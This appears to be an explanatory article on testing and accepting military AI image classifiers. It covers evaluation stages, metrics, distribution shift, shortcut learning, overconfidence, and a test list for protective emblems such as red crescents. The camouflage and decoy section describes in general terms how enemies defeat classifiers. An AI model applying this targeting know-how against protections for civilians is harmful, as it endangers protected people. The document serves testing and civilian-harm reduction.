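# Operational testing and acceptance of military AI, and why systems that pass can misclassify in use

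## The stages from development to live use, and what each one measures

Operational testing of military AI means trying out a system with the kind of people who will use it, in conditions close to those of a real mission. It is one of several checks between a developer's laboratory and a unit in the field. Some of the systems that go through these checks detect and classify objects, such as vehicles in drone video or a type of building in a satellite image. One example is Maven, a Pentagon project that dates from 2017. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

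In older programs, a person wrote the rules. In machine learning, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it has learned a procedure. Nobody can read that procedure line by line to check it, so testers have to try the model on some inputs and infer how it will behave on others. That inference can fail even when every test went well. For example, a model may score highly at each stage and still label an ambulance with a red crescent on its roof as a military truck, because the data held few or no such ambulances.

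The most complete public documents on this testing come from the United States, whose Department of Defense is now also called the Department of War.

### From developmental test to live use

Developmental testing comes first and measures whether the system meets its specification. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) defines it as testing by contractors and the government to get feedback on the design before production or deployment. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees it. For a vehicle classifier, the specification might require the software to find nine in ten armoured vehicles (an invented figure) in daylight video from a given height, and the testers would run it on labelled images and count how many it finds.

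Before the next stage, officials hold an operational test readiness review to go over the developmental test results, progress against key requirements and the remaining technical risks. For AI, the Department of Defense's guidebook adds unforeseen behaviour and any marked change in performance after a small change in test conditions to the list. Such changes in performance deserve particular attention, because a system's average result from developmental testing is a poor guide to its performance on other days if it finds a much smaller share of vehicles when the sun is slightly lower.

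Operational testing measures whether typical users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires testers to use a system representative of the one that will be produced or fielded, with trained operators, in conditions that include the relevant extremes. They judge the system's operational effectiveness, roughly whether a unit can accomplish its mission with it, and its suitability, roughly whether the unit can keep it working. Each military department has its own agency for this, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Above these agencies, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, also the abbreviation for the director's office) reports independently on the programs on an oversight list and, as GAO notes, must by law approve the operational test plans of every major acquisition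 program. That duty remains despite the staff cuts the Secretary of Defense ordered at the office in May 2025.

Operational testers may reuse developmental test results, which reduces the number of trials needed, but the Department of Defense requires them to formally score the data first to decide whether it is suitable for operational testing. They must also re-examine data they have already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected it. This rule probably matters more for machine learning than for most equipment. Developers retrain models often, so a result from March may describe a model that is no longer in use by June.

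Acceptance is the decision to allow a system into the field, with or without limits on its use. A milestone decision authority, the official who lets a program move to its next phase, makes that decision, not the testers. Where that official is the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, under the instruction the under secretary "considers" the operational test reports to inform decisions about risk. A report, good or bad, therefore does not by itself determine whether a system is fielded. Shortly before fielding, officials also check the system against Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

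Monitoring during live use measures whether the system still performs as it did in the tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the program manager to set the criteria that will trigger new testing after fielding. It also requires the test organisations to make it possible to detect data drift, a change over time in the system's inputs. Evidence from the field should go back to the testers. But when GAO surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

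### The manual and the guidebook

DOT&E issued Manual 5000.101 on 9 December 2024, the same day as Instruction 5000.98. The manual applies the instruction's general rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers a vehicle classifier but not a language model that ranks the classifier's findings. This gap already matters in practice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, says US Central Command used the language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

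For the systems it covers, the Department of Defense's manual requires test planners to report measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, test the model together with the rest of the system and its users, evaluate the consequences of errors, and withhold some test data from the developer. They must also account for the same training data producing different models in different training runs. The manual sets no pass mark. Each program derives its own from its requirements, so passing can mean different things in different programs.

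The February 2025 guidebook comes from a different office, the developmental test office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and advises government test teams on the earlier stage. The manual is policy, while the guidebook is guidance. GAO explains that policies require a course of action and that guidance is generally optional.

Both the manual and the guidebook were current in mid-2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual in July 2026 and showed no changes or related memoranda. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no revision of the guidebook as of June. Either may have changed since. They may also carry less weight than they did, because in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. The Pentagon's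 AI strategy of January 2026 then set up a Barrier Removal Board which, according to War on the Rocks, can waive requirements not based on statute, including those for testing. The board can presumably waive the manual's requirements, since they are department policy, but it cannot waive DOT&E's approval of test plans for major programs, which is required by statute.

The UK Ministry of Defence calls its 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarises the directive as covering topics from ethics governance to safety, security and assurance. Its entry, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, still gave the November 2024 version in April 2026. *Principles into Practice*, a British tool on which the defence laboratory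 Dstl collaborated, divides a system's life into development, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, and notes that under JSP 936 different systems may need different life cycles. These stages follow the system through to its retirement, which the American manual leaves out. The American stages are instead divided by institution, with a separate body in charge of operational testing.

### Four levels: model, integrated system, human use, operation

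Since August 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has been under the same under secretary who oversees developmental test, according to GAO. Its test frameworks, which the Department of Defense's guidebook summarises, divide the work into four overlapping levels rather than stages. Unlike a stage, which is a period with somebody in charge of it, a level is a part of the problem, and testers may work on all four levels within one stage.

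In model-level tests, testers run the trained classifier on data held back from training, usually away from the rest of the equipment, and measure how often it is right and how well it handles altered or hostile inputs. In system-level tests, they connect it to its camera, computer and data links. Components that work alone can malfunction when combined, and a dirty lens or new hardware may be enough to degrade the model's output.

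CDAO lists thirteen things to examine at the level of human use, including whether operators know the system's limits, whether their workload is bearable, and whether they rely on the system as much as its performance warrants. It wants testers to assess the training with representative service members rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews picked for their skill.

Operational-level testing examines people, machine and mission together. CDAO calls this "operational test and evaluation", a term that can mislead. The office uses it for any testing under realistic mission conditions, from early development onwards, which is why the guidebook relabels it "mission-informed" testing. A system can therefore have been through operational test in CDAO's sense without an independent agency ever having tried it with a crew.

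Testing is needed at all four levels because success at one is a poor guide to success at another. CDAO holds that a model's behaviour in a laboratory test is likely to differ significantly from its behaviour in operational use. It also warns that a system trained on unrepresentative data will probably be ineffective, but may look effective if the test data are unrepresentative too. The score then reflects the similarity between the two datasets.

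### Recall, precision and the decision threshold

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image of a vehicle, to one of a set of classes. It usually also gives a confidence score, often a number between 0 and 1. The score need not equal the chance that the answer is right. Answers with a score of 0.9 may be correct nine times in ten, or six, and the only way to find out is to count how many are correct. Somebody chooses a decision threshold, the score at or above which the system reports an object.

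Suppose testers run a classifier on 1,000 images, of which 100 show an armoured vehicle and 900 some other vehicle. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Armoured, reported | Armoured, missed | Other, reported (false alarms) | Other, not reported | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 180 | 720 | 97% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 840 | 90% | 60% |
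| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 890 | 70% | 87.5% |

Recall is the share of objects in a class that the system correctly identifies. At a threshold of 0.5, the system finds 90 of the 100 armoured vehicles, so recall is 90%. Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct. At the same threshold, the system reports 150 armoured vehicles and 90 of those reports are correct, so precision is 60%.

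The model is the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 50 false alarms but adds 20 missed vehicles, while lowering it to 0.3 increases false alarms and reduces misses. The best threshold depends on the job. An analyst who checks every report by eye may prefer the lowest one, whereas a commander whose weapons crew acts on the reports has reason to worry more about false alarms. The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore cautions about scores such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which treat the two as equally important when in most real missions they are not. It makes testers responsible for checking that the measure in use reflects what matters to the people who will operate the system.

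Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is an even weaker guide. In the table, it rises from 93% to 96% as the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.8, while the number of missed armoured vehicles triples. A program that never reported an armoured vehicle would be 90% accurate. The guidebook gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

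None of these figures shows which vehicles the classifier got wrong. Six of the ten false alarms at 0.8 could be ambulances with a red crescent, and the numbers in the row would be the same. A higher threshold may not help, because a wrong answer can have a high score. When there are many classes, averaging can also hide a failure. In another invented example, nine common classes have 1,000 images each and 95% recall, while one rare class has ten images, all misclassified. Recall is 94.9% if testers pool all the counts, which the guidebook calls the micro-average, and 85.5% if they average the recall of the ten classes, which is the macro-average. Neither average shows that one class failed completely, so testers can see this only if the results are listed by class.

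Precision also depends on the mix of objects. Suppose the same software, with its threshold still at 0.8 and its error rates unchanged, is used in an area where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured instead of one in ten. Among 10,000 vehicles, it will find 70 of the 100 armoured ones and raise about 110 false alarms. Its precision falls from 87.5% to about 39%.

A test result applies to a particular model, threshold and set of images, and each hand-over from one stage to the next changes at least one of them. The British government booklet *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* states that assurance provides confidence but not a guarantee. It advises testers to try to make the system misbehave, and to suspect that they haven't tried hard enough if they find no failures. Each hand-over therefore requires a new judgement about what a pass at one stage shows about the next, and with how much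 confidence.

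## Why a classifier that passed its test fails under new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it encounters in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and will sometimes behave unexpectedly in them. The harm depends on how often the new conditions occur and how badly the model performs in them.

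### One model, two mixes of scenes

Suppose testers sort all the images into groups that do not overlap, such as familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The overall error is the sum over the groups of each group's share of the images (w) times its error rate (e):

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

A vehicle classifier might be wrong on 3% of familiar scenes and 40% of unfamiliar ones. These figures, and the two mixes of scenes below, are invented.

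| Mix | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, 95/5 | 0.95 × 3% = 2.85% | 0.05 × 40% = 2% | 4.85% |
| Field, 50/50 | 0.50 × 3% = 1.5% | 0.50 × 40% = 20% | 21.5% |

The model is identical in both rows. If the requirement were 95% accuracy, it would pass the test but fall far short in the field. It would also have failed the test if unfamiliar scenes had made up slightly more than 5.4% of the images, so the choice of mix largely determined the result.

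The mix of scenes also affects what developers work on. If they cut the error on familiar scenes from 3% to 1%, the test error falls substantially, from 4.85% to 2.95%, but the field error falls only from 21.5% to 20.5%.

Testers who have measured each group's error rate can get a better forecast by putting the expected field shares into the formula. This works only if the error rates within the groups stay the same and the test includes every group. A group missing from the test doesn't affect the score, even if the model would misclassify every image in it.

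### Changed images and changed proportions

A classifier may have learned to recognise missile launchers from drone video taken at a slant in summer. From that angle, a launcher's wheels, raised tube and long shadow are visible, and the model relies on numerical features that roughly correspond to these. From nearly overhead, the wheels disappear and the tube becomes a thin rectangle. Snow can cover the outline, and an infrared camera records heat instead of colour, so a launcher with a cold engine may hardly stand out. Under these conditions, the features that separated launchers from trucks in training no longer do so.

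Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much accuracy falls when the radar's viewing angle changes. The experiment used ATRNet-STAR, a public set of images of 40 civilian vehicle types taken with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images from radar echoes. Shaya trained networks on images from some depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and tested them on the others. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

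More varied training data did not solve the problem. Every network had the same number of training images, 230 per vehicle type, so adding an angle left fewer images for each angle. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9%. Shaya did not test whether much more data at every angle would help. When the number of images is fixed, though, images taken close to the conditions of use seem to help more than variety for its own sake.

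The proportions of the classes can change even when the images of each class look the same as before. Suppose nine in ten training images showed trucks and one in ten showed launchers. A blurred image has features that are three times as common among launchers as among trucks. A model that has learned the training proportions will estimate the chance of a launcher as (0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 25%, and report a truck. Near a missile unit where launchers and trucks are equally common, the correct chance for the same image is 75%. Testers can adjust for this if they know the proportions in the field, but before an operation they can often only guess.

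### Objects that have no label

A classifier whose only labels are truck, tank and launcher will give one of those labels to a combine harvester. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into shares that add up to one, using a formula called softmax:

share of class k = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

If the raw scores for the harvester are 4 for truck, 2 for tank and 1 for launcher (invented values), softmax gives truck 84%. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 also give truck 84%, because only the differences between the scores matter. An image that fits every class badly can therefore get the same confidence as one that fits "truck" well.

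Adding an "other" label helps, but the model has to learn that label from examples too, and no collection of examples contains everything found on a farm or a street. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration where an executive of a military sensor company said a targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The demonstration video showed a tree and a person walking through a parking lot marked as identical targets.

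A classifier may also have a label for a vehicle type but no training images of it under the conditions of use. Shaya trained networks on all 40 vehicle types at 15° and on only 30 of them at 60°, then tested them at 60°. Accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°, so adding 60° images of the other 30 types made the networks worse at recognizing these ten. The networks misclassified 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of the other 30, whereas random guessing among all 40 types would have done so for 75%. They had apparently learned to associate the appearance of a steep angle with the 30 types shown at that angle in training.

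This could easily happen in a military program. If developers add overhead images of tanks but none of buses, the classifier may label more buses as tanks. Accuracy on the 30 types with full data was 68.6%, so a user who looked mainly at those types would have little reason to doubt the results on the others.

### Relying on the background instead of the vehicle

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training images, using any features that help. Suppose most launchers in those images stood on concrete and most trucks stood on dirt. Concrete is easy to detect, so a model that responds to it will quickly make fewer errors, and further training may do little to make it use the launcher's shape. If the test images come from the same sites, the model will score well. In the field, it will label a truck parked on concrete as a launcher. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

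The best-documented military case is MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that US agencies released in the late 1990s. In its standard test, networks train on images taken at 17° and are tested on images taken at 15° in similar grassland. Scores have been near 99% for several years. Shaya recounts that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by using ground clutter common to the training and test images.

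Shaya repeated the check with a modern network and also applied it to ATRNet-STAR. Shaya trained and tested one network on whole images, another on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and a third on images with everything outside that square blanked out. To test a change of scene, Shaya trained the networks on images from sandstone and bare-soil sites and tested them on images from factory, urban and woodland sites.

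| Accuracy reported by Shaya | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network given only MSTAR images with no vehicle in them still identified the correct vehicle almost three times in four. This shows that the background contains information that identifies the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, examined eight networks trained on whole MSTAR images. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background clutter, and replaced these regions with noise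 in every combination. They then used the changes in the correct class's score to calculate each region's average contribution, known as its Shapley value.

Clutter accounted for 27 to 50% of the total, and in four of the eight networks it contributed more than the vehicle. All eight scored between 93 and 98% on the test images, and the network with the highest score relied most on clutter. Li and colleagues trace this reliance on clutter partly to the contrast between vehicle and ground, which varied from class to class in much the same way in the training and test images. Relying on clutter therefore helped the networks score well on the standard test.

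In Shaya's table, changing the scene cut accuracy from 96.8% to 22.8% for the network trained with the background and from 94.7% to 30.8% for the network trained without it. The second network did better in the new scenes, so the background had become misleading. But it still lost most of its accuracy, which means that most of the loss must have some cause other than the ground outside the 80-pixel-wide square kept around each vehicle. Some ground was still visible inside the square, because a typical vehicle was only about 45 pixels wide, and the vehicles' own echoes may also have looked different in the new scenes. A classifier may therefore still fail after testers find and remove a background shortcut.

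Cropping also has an uncertain effect on standard test results. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports a significantly better result on MSTAR after training on the vehicle alone, while Shaya's network did slightly worse when trained that way. Comparing the two training methods on new scenes is more informative than either result.

### Weak subgroups and gaps between regions

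Even when testers list results by class, a high score for a class can hide poor results on a subgroup. Suppose a test has 1,000 images of trucks, and the classifier finds 912 of 950 cargo trucks but only 20 of 50 water tankers. Recall for the class is 93.2%, although the system misses three tankers in five. The same could happen with ambulances that carry a protective emblem, if the labels count them as trucks. Nobody will notice unless the test data record which trucks are tankers or ambulances.

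*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a large civilian example based on satellite images. In its version of Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a model assigns images to 62 categories of building and land use. The model trained on images from 2002 to 2013. On other images from those years, its accuracy was 59.7% overall and 69.1% in Africa, one of its two best regions. On images from 2016 onwards, overall accuracy fell to 53.0%. Accuracy fell to 32.3% in Africa and was between 55 and 59% in the other four regions.

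Testers who had broken down the earlier results by region would have found no problem in the results for Africa. The large gap appeared only when time and region changed together, which is a reason to test combinations of conditions as well as single ones.

To check whether the later images were harder to classify, *WILDS* replaced half the training data with images from 2013 onwards, keeping the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%, so much of the loss came from the shift. A different mix of categories may explain part of it, since African images showed many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities. A shortage of training images cannot be the whole explanation. Oceania also had few, yet its accuracy held up, perhaps because its buildings looked more like those in regions with plenty of data. *WILDS* also found no sharp drop linked to a satellite sensor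 introduced in 2014.

These results are old, but the gap has persisted. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, reran the test with another standard network and ten training methods. The best method raised overall accuracy from 46.7% to 50.2%. In the worst region, it reached 31.5%, compared with 30.7% for ordinary training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Regional figures may also be too coarse. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same images by country because conditions vary so much within continents. A classifier could therefore score acceptably for Asia as a whole but poorly for a single Asian country.

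### Whether large pretrained models narrow the gaps

Foundation models train on very large image collections before developers adapt them to a particular task. There is some evidence that they perform better in unfamiliar places. *GeoBS* (2025) found significantly less geographic bias in foundation models for satellite images than in models built for one task. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a general vision model from Meta, reports a relative gap between Europe and Africa of just over 14%, down from more than 17% for the model's predecessor, although not on satellite images.

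*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used FMoW to test further training of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP did poorly without further training on the task and much better with it. On later images, the paper's new training method tied with a standard baseline for the best accuracy in the weakest group.

A model with a higher average score can still have larger gaps in performance between places or conditions. In *GeoBS*, the more accurate of two satellite foundation models had a much stronger geographic bias. *FairRSFM* (2026) compared results across types of vegetation and climate. On a land-cover task, one foundation model scored about 60 out of 100 overall and 46 in its weakest group. A correction during training raised these scores to about 63 and 50, but the same correction lowered both scores on a different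 task.

A program that picks a model by its score at home may pick the wrong one for use abroad. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) moved models from North America to Britain without giving them any local census data, and their ranking changed sharply. Two models built around geographic location scored about 0.51, while DINOv3 scored 0.33.

*SatoyamaCT* (2026) used images closer to those from military sensors. It tested how well four pretrained models recognized animals in night-time infrared images from three Japanese regions. All four were least accurate in Wakayama. A method that concentrates training on the weakest group reduced Wakayama's accuracy gap from 14.3 to 8.5 percentage points.

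Shaya also repeated the radar tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% against the ordinary network's 73.3%, which means it had learned more about the background. On new ATRNet-STAR scenes it was right 16.8% of the time, less often than the ordinary network. The benchmark's official results put the two in the opposite order, but in both sets of results SARATR-X was far from usable on new scenes.

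None of these studies tested a fielded military system, and their scores are on different scales. They give a program reason to try a foundation model, but not to skip testing in the region of use.

### High confidence with low accuracy

Training pushes a classifier to give the correct class a score close to 1 on the training images, but it does little to control the score on kinds of images that the training data lacked. If the features that the classifier detects in such an image are typical of one class, the score can be as high as it was on the training images. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the share of its answers that are right. Since that share depends on the images, a classifier can be well calibrated in the test and badly miscalibrated in the field.

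Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described the best-known military example in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recogniser first worked with a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile, then with another that searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. If that means an average confidence score of 0.9, a user would expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get about 75.

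Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the example cannot show which change caused the failure. Defense One also does not give the number of images or an exact accuracy for the original conditions. Later accounts have made the example sound more operational than it was. In March 2026, Military Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test of an experimental program.

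Errors made with high confidence get past a safeguard that sends only low-scoring cases to a person. *WILDS* cites a finding by Jones and colleagues (2021) that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can worsen its results for minority groups. Shaya proposes a rule that does not depend on the model's confidence. The operator's system has the angle of each image, so it can compare that angle with the training data for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The same could be done for a known change of sensor or season, but not for an object that nobody thought to record.

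### Project Maven's published accuracy

The public accuracy figures for Maven come from different years and probably measure different things. The project's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to identify objects in video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits Defense One, reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

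The lower figures now in circulation come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, which would include snow, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Military Times was still using these figures in March 2026, so newer ones had probably not become public. The 2024 figures may well not describe the current software.

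The objects, sensors and scoring may all have changed, so the fall from 80% to 60% does not show that Maven got worse. The figure for bad weather is more informative, but without the share of images it applies to, we can't tell how accurate Maven was in other weather. Suppose accuracy in bad weather was exactly 30% and the overall 60% covered all weather. Accuracy on the remaining images would then be 70% if a quarter of all images showed bad weather, and 90% if half did. Military Times also gives no separate figure for analysts in bad weather, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the software and how much from images that nobody could read well.

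### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike weather, an enemy deliberately tries to defeat a classifier. Camouflage hides the features the model relies on. A net over a tank breaks up its outline and covers the turret, so the score for "tank" falls below the threshold and the system reports nothing. Decoys imitate those features, so the system reports a wooden launcher with the right shape and shadow as a real one.

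Something as simple as a paper label can fool a classifier. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition model classified the apple as an iPod.

An enemy can deliberately change the group shares in the error formula. If netted tanks make up 2% of the test images and the classifier misses most of them, these misses lower the test score only slightly. Once enemy crews learn that nets work, most of their tanks may have one. A forecast based on the test shares will then be too optimistic, even if testers measured every error rate correctly.

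Ukrainian experience suggests how large the effect can be. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because they are all still camouflaged. No published test supports his estimate, and he did not say how many of the remaining targets the system missed and how many it misidentified. The estimate still deserves some weight, because a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such systems can do.

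Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage. At his company, as at every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

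## Deciding which symbols and regional cues must be tested

The error formula covers only the groups of images that somebody thought to include. Before testers collect any data, they need a list of the objects, markings and activities that the system must handle where a unit will use it.

Testers start with the mission when they list the symbols and regional cues to test. If analysts use a classifier to count trucks on a road, labelling an ambulance as an army truck makes the count wrong by one. If a targeting cell uses the same classifier to nominate trucks for attack, the same error may lead to a strike that kills a patient. Once testers know which decisions depend on the output, they can go through the classes the system reports and ask what else in the area would look similar to the sensor. They also ask which people and places in the area have legal protection, and whether the sensor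 could show that they are protected.

### What the markings mean in law

| Marking | What it identifies | Legal basis | Protective emblem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, red crescent or red crystal on white | Medical services and certain humanitarian operations | Geneva Conventions; a 2005 protocol for the crystal | Yes |
| Blue and white shield | Cultural property, such as a museum, archive or monument | Hague Convention of 1954 | Yes |
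| Blue triangle on orange | Civil defence, such as rescue teams and public shelters | Additional Protocol I of 1977 | Yes |
| United Nations emblem or "UN" lettering | The organisation | Additional Protocol I restricts its use | No |
| Aid organisation's logo | The organisation | None specific to the logo | No |

The red cross, crescent and crystal signal protections that the law of war gives to medical services and certain humanitarian operations, according to *Conceive, standardize, integrate* by D'Cunha (2024), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). People are protected because of the work they do, and the emblem makes that protection visible. A hospital is therefore protected even if it has never displayed an emblem, and painting a cross on an ammunition truck does not protect it.

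United Nations markings need more care, because the same letters appear on food trucks and on peacekeepers' armoured vehicles. Peacekeepers have the same protection as civilians only while they stay out of the fighting. Charity workers are normally civilians, and Articles 70 and 71 of Additional Protocol I add rules on relief operations and their staff. A charity's logo is evidence of who its workers are, but they are still protected if it has washed off.

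D'Cunha recounts that the founders of the Red Cross chose a simple design partly so that people could reproduce it quickly in wartime. But simple designs have many look-alikes. In a greyscale image, a pharmacy's green cross can look the same as a red one, and the Tunisian flag has a red crescent on a white disc. Testers also need examples of look-alikes to find out whether the system has learned the emblem or just any cross.

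### Objects and habits that change the meaning of a scene

A regional cue is a local object, building style, vehicle, garment or habit that changes what a scene means in a given area. Many come from aid work. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 article on the US law and security site Just Security, notes that aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store goods in secure compounds, use radios heavily and keep in touch with armed groups to avoid attack. Military units do all of these things too. Visible markings don't always protect aid workers. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen.

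Water containers should also be tested. People had loaded water jugs into a car before the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, and before an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon in November 2023. Just Security suspects that software may have matched these scenes to a pattern from earlier car bombings, but concedes that outsiders can't know how the targets were selected. The cases justify a test item whether or not software was involved, because if analysts can mistake water for explosives, they can also put that mistake into the labels from which a classifier learns.

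Other cues take local knowledge to spot. A pick-up with eight men in the back may be a militia patrol in one district and the only public transport in another. A long hoe on a shoulder resembles a rifle from above, and a loose coat can hide the outline that distinguishes the two. High walls around a house may indicate a headquarters, or may just be how families in the region build. In infrared, a bread oven or brick kiln appears as a hot spot among cool buildings, as does a parked vehicle with a warm engine.

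Such misunderstandings are common with or without AI. CNA, a US research organisation, analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from 20 years of military operations. It reported in a February 2023 paper that most involved poor knowledge of the civilian environment: forces did not notice civilians near a target, mistook them for combatants, or failed to recognise humanitarian work.

### A list for an invented theatre

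Suppose a unit takes a drone system to a river province. The drone has a colour camera for daylight and an infrared camera for night. The system flags rocket launchers, armoured vehicles, armed people and the loading of weapons, and a targeting cell reviews the flags. The province and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Look-alikes | Visibility to the sensor | Expected frequency | Harm if missed | Required system behaviour |
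|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, red crescent on roof | Army truck on the same chassis | Colour: clear at low altitude. Infrared: no emblem | 10 a week | Deaths of patients and medics | Alert the operator and withhold the nomination |
| Armoured ambulance, small red cross on side | Troop carrier of the same model | Colour: from the side only. Infrared: no emblem | 2 a week | Deaths of patients and medics | Require a side view in colour before any nomination |
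| Clinic without an emblem | Large house used as a headquarters | No marking to see | 6 buildings | Deaths of patients and staff | Check the no-strike list; do not treat a missing emblem as evidence |
| Museum, blue and white shield by the door | Government office | Shield too small to see from the air | 1 building | Loss of cultural property | Check the no-strike list |
| Civil defence truck, blue triangle on door | Military engineers' truck | Colour: from the side only. Infrared: no triangle | 1 a week, 20 a day after shelling | Deaths of rescuers and trapped people | Alert the operator and withhold the nomination |
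| White UN armoured vehicle | Troop carrier | Colour: clear. Infrared: like any armoured vehicle | 5 a week | Deaths of UN staff | Compare with notified routes and refer to an analyst |
| Charity's food convoy | Military supply convoy | Colour: logos at low altitude. Infrared: no logos | 3 a month | Deaths of aid workers, lost food | Compare with notified routes and refer to an analyst |
| Family loading water containers | People loading explosives | Both cameras: shape but not contents | 400 a day | Deaths of a family | Do not report weapons on the basis of containers alone |
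| Irrigation pipes on a pick-up | Rocket launcher | Both cameras: long tubes | 50 a day | Death of a farmer | Report "unknown" unless a launching frame is visible |
| Farmer carrying a hoe | Rifleman | Both cameras: a few pixels | 200 a day | Death of a farmer | Report "person", not "armed person" |

The visibility column can change what testers do with an item. The shield on the museum is a protective emblem in law, but testing whether the classifier recognises it is pointless if the drone can never see it. The museum's safety depends on the no-strike list, a register of places that forces must not attack. Testers can shift the museum's recorded position by 50 metres, or leave its entry out of one copy of the list, and check whether the system still withholds the nomination or at least warns that its data are incomplete.

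The number of pixels across a painted emblem is roughly its width divided by the width of ground that one pixel covers. A cross one metre wide spans 20 pixels at 5 centimetres per pixel. At 30 centimetres per pixel it spans about three, so each arm is about one pixel wide, and a crescent of that size would be a blur. If the unit will usually fly at the altitude that gives 30 centimetres per pixel, a good result on sharper images is weak evidence of how the system will perform on the mission.

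### Why frequency is a poor guide to priority

Testers with limited time might be tempted to begin with the most common items. A better starting point is the harm they can expect from each one:

expected harm = number of encounters × chance of a misreading × harm per misreading

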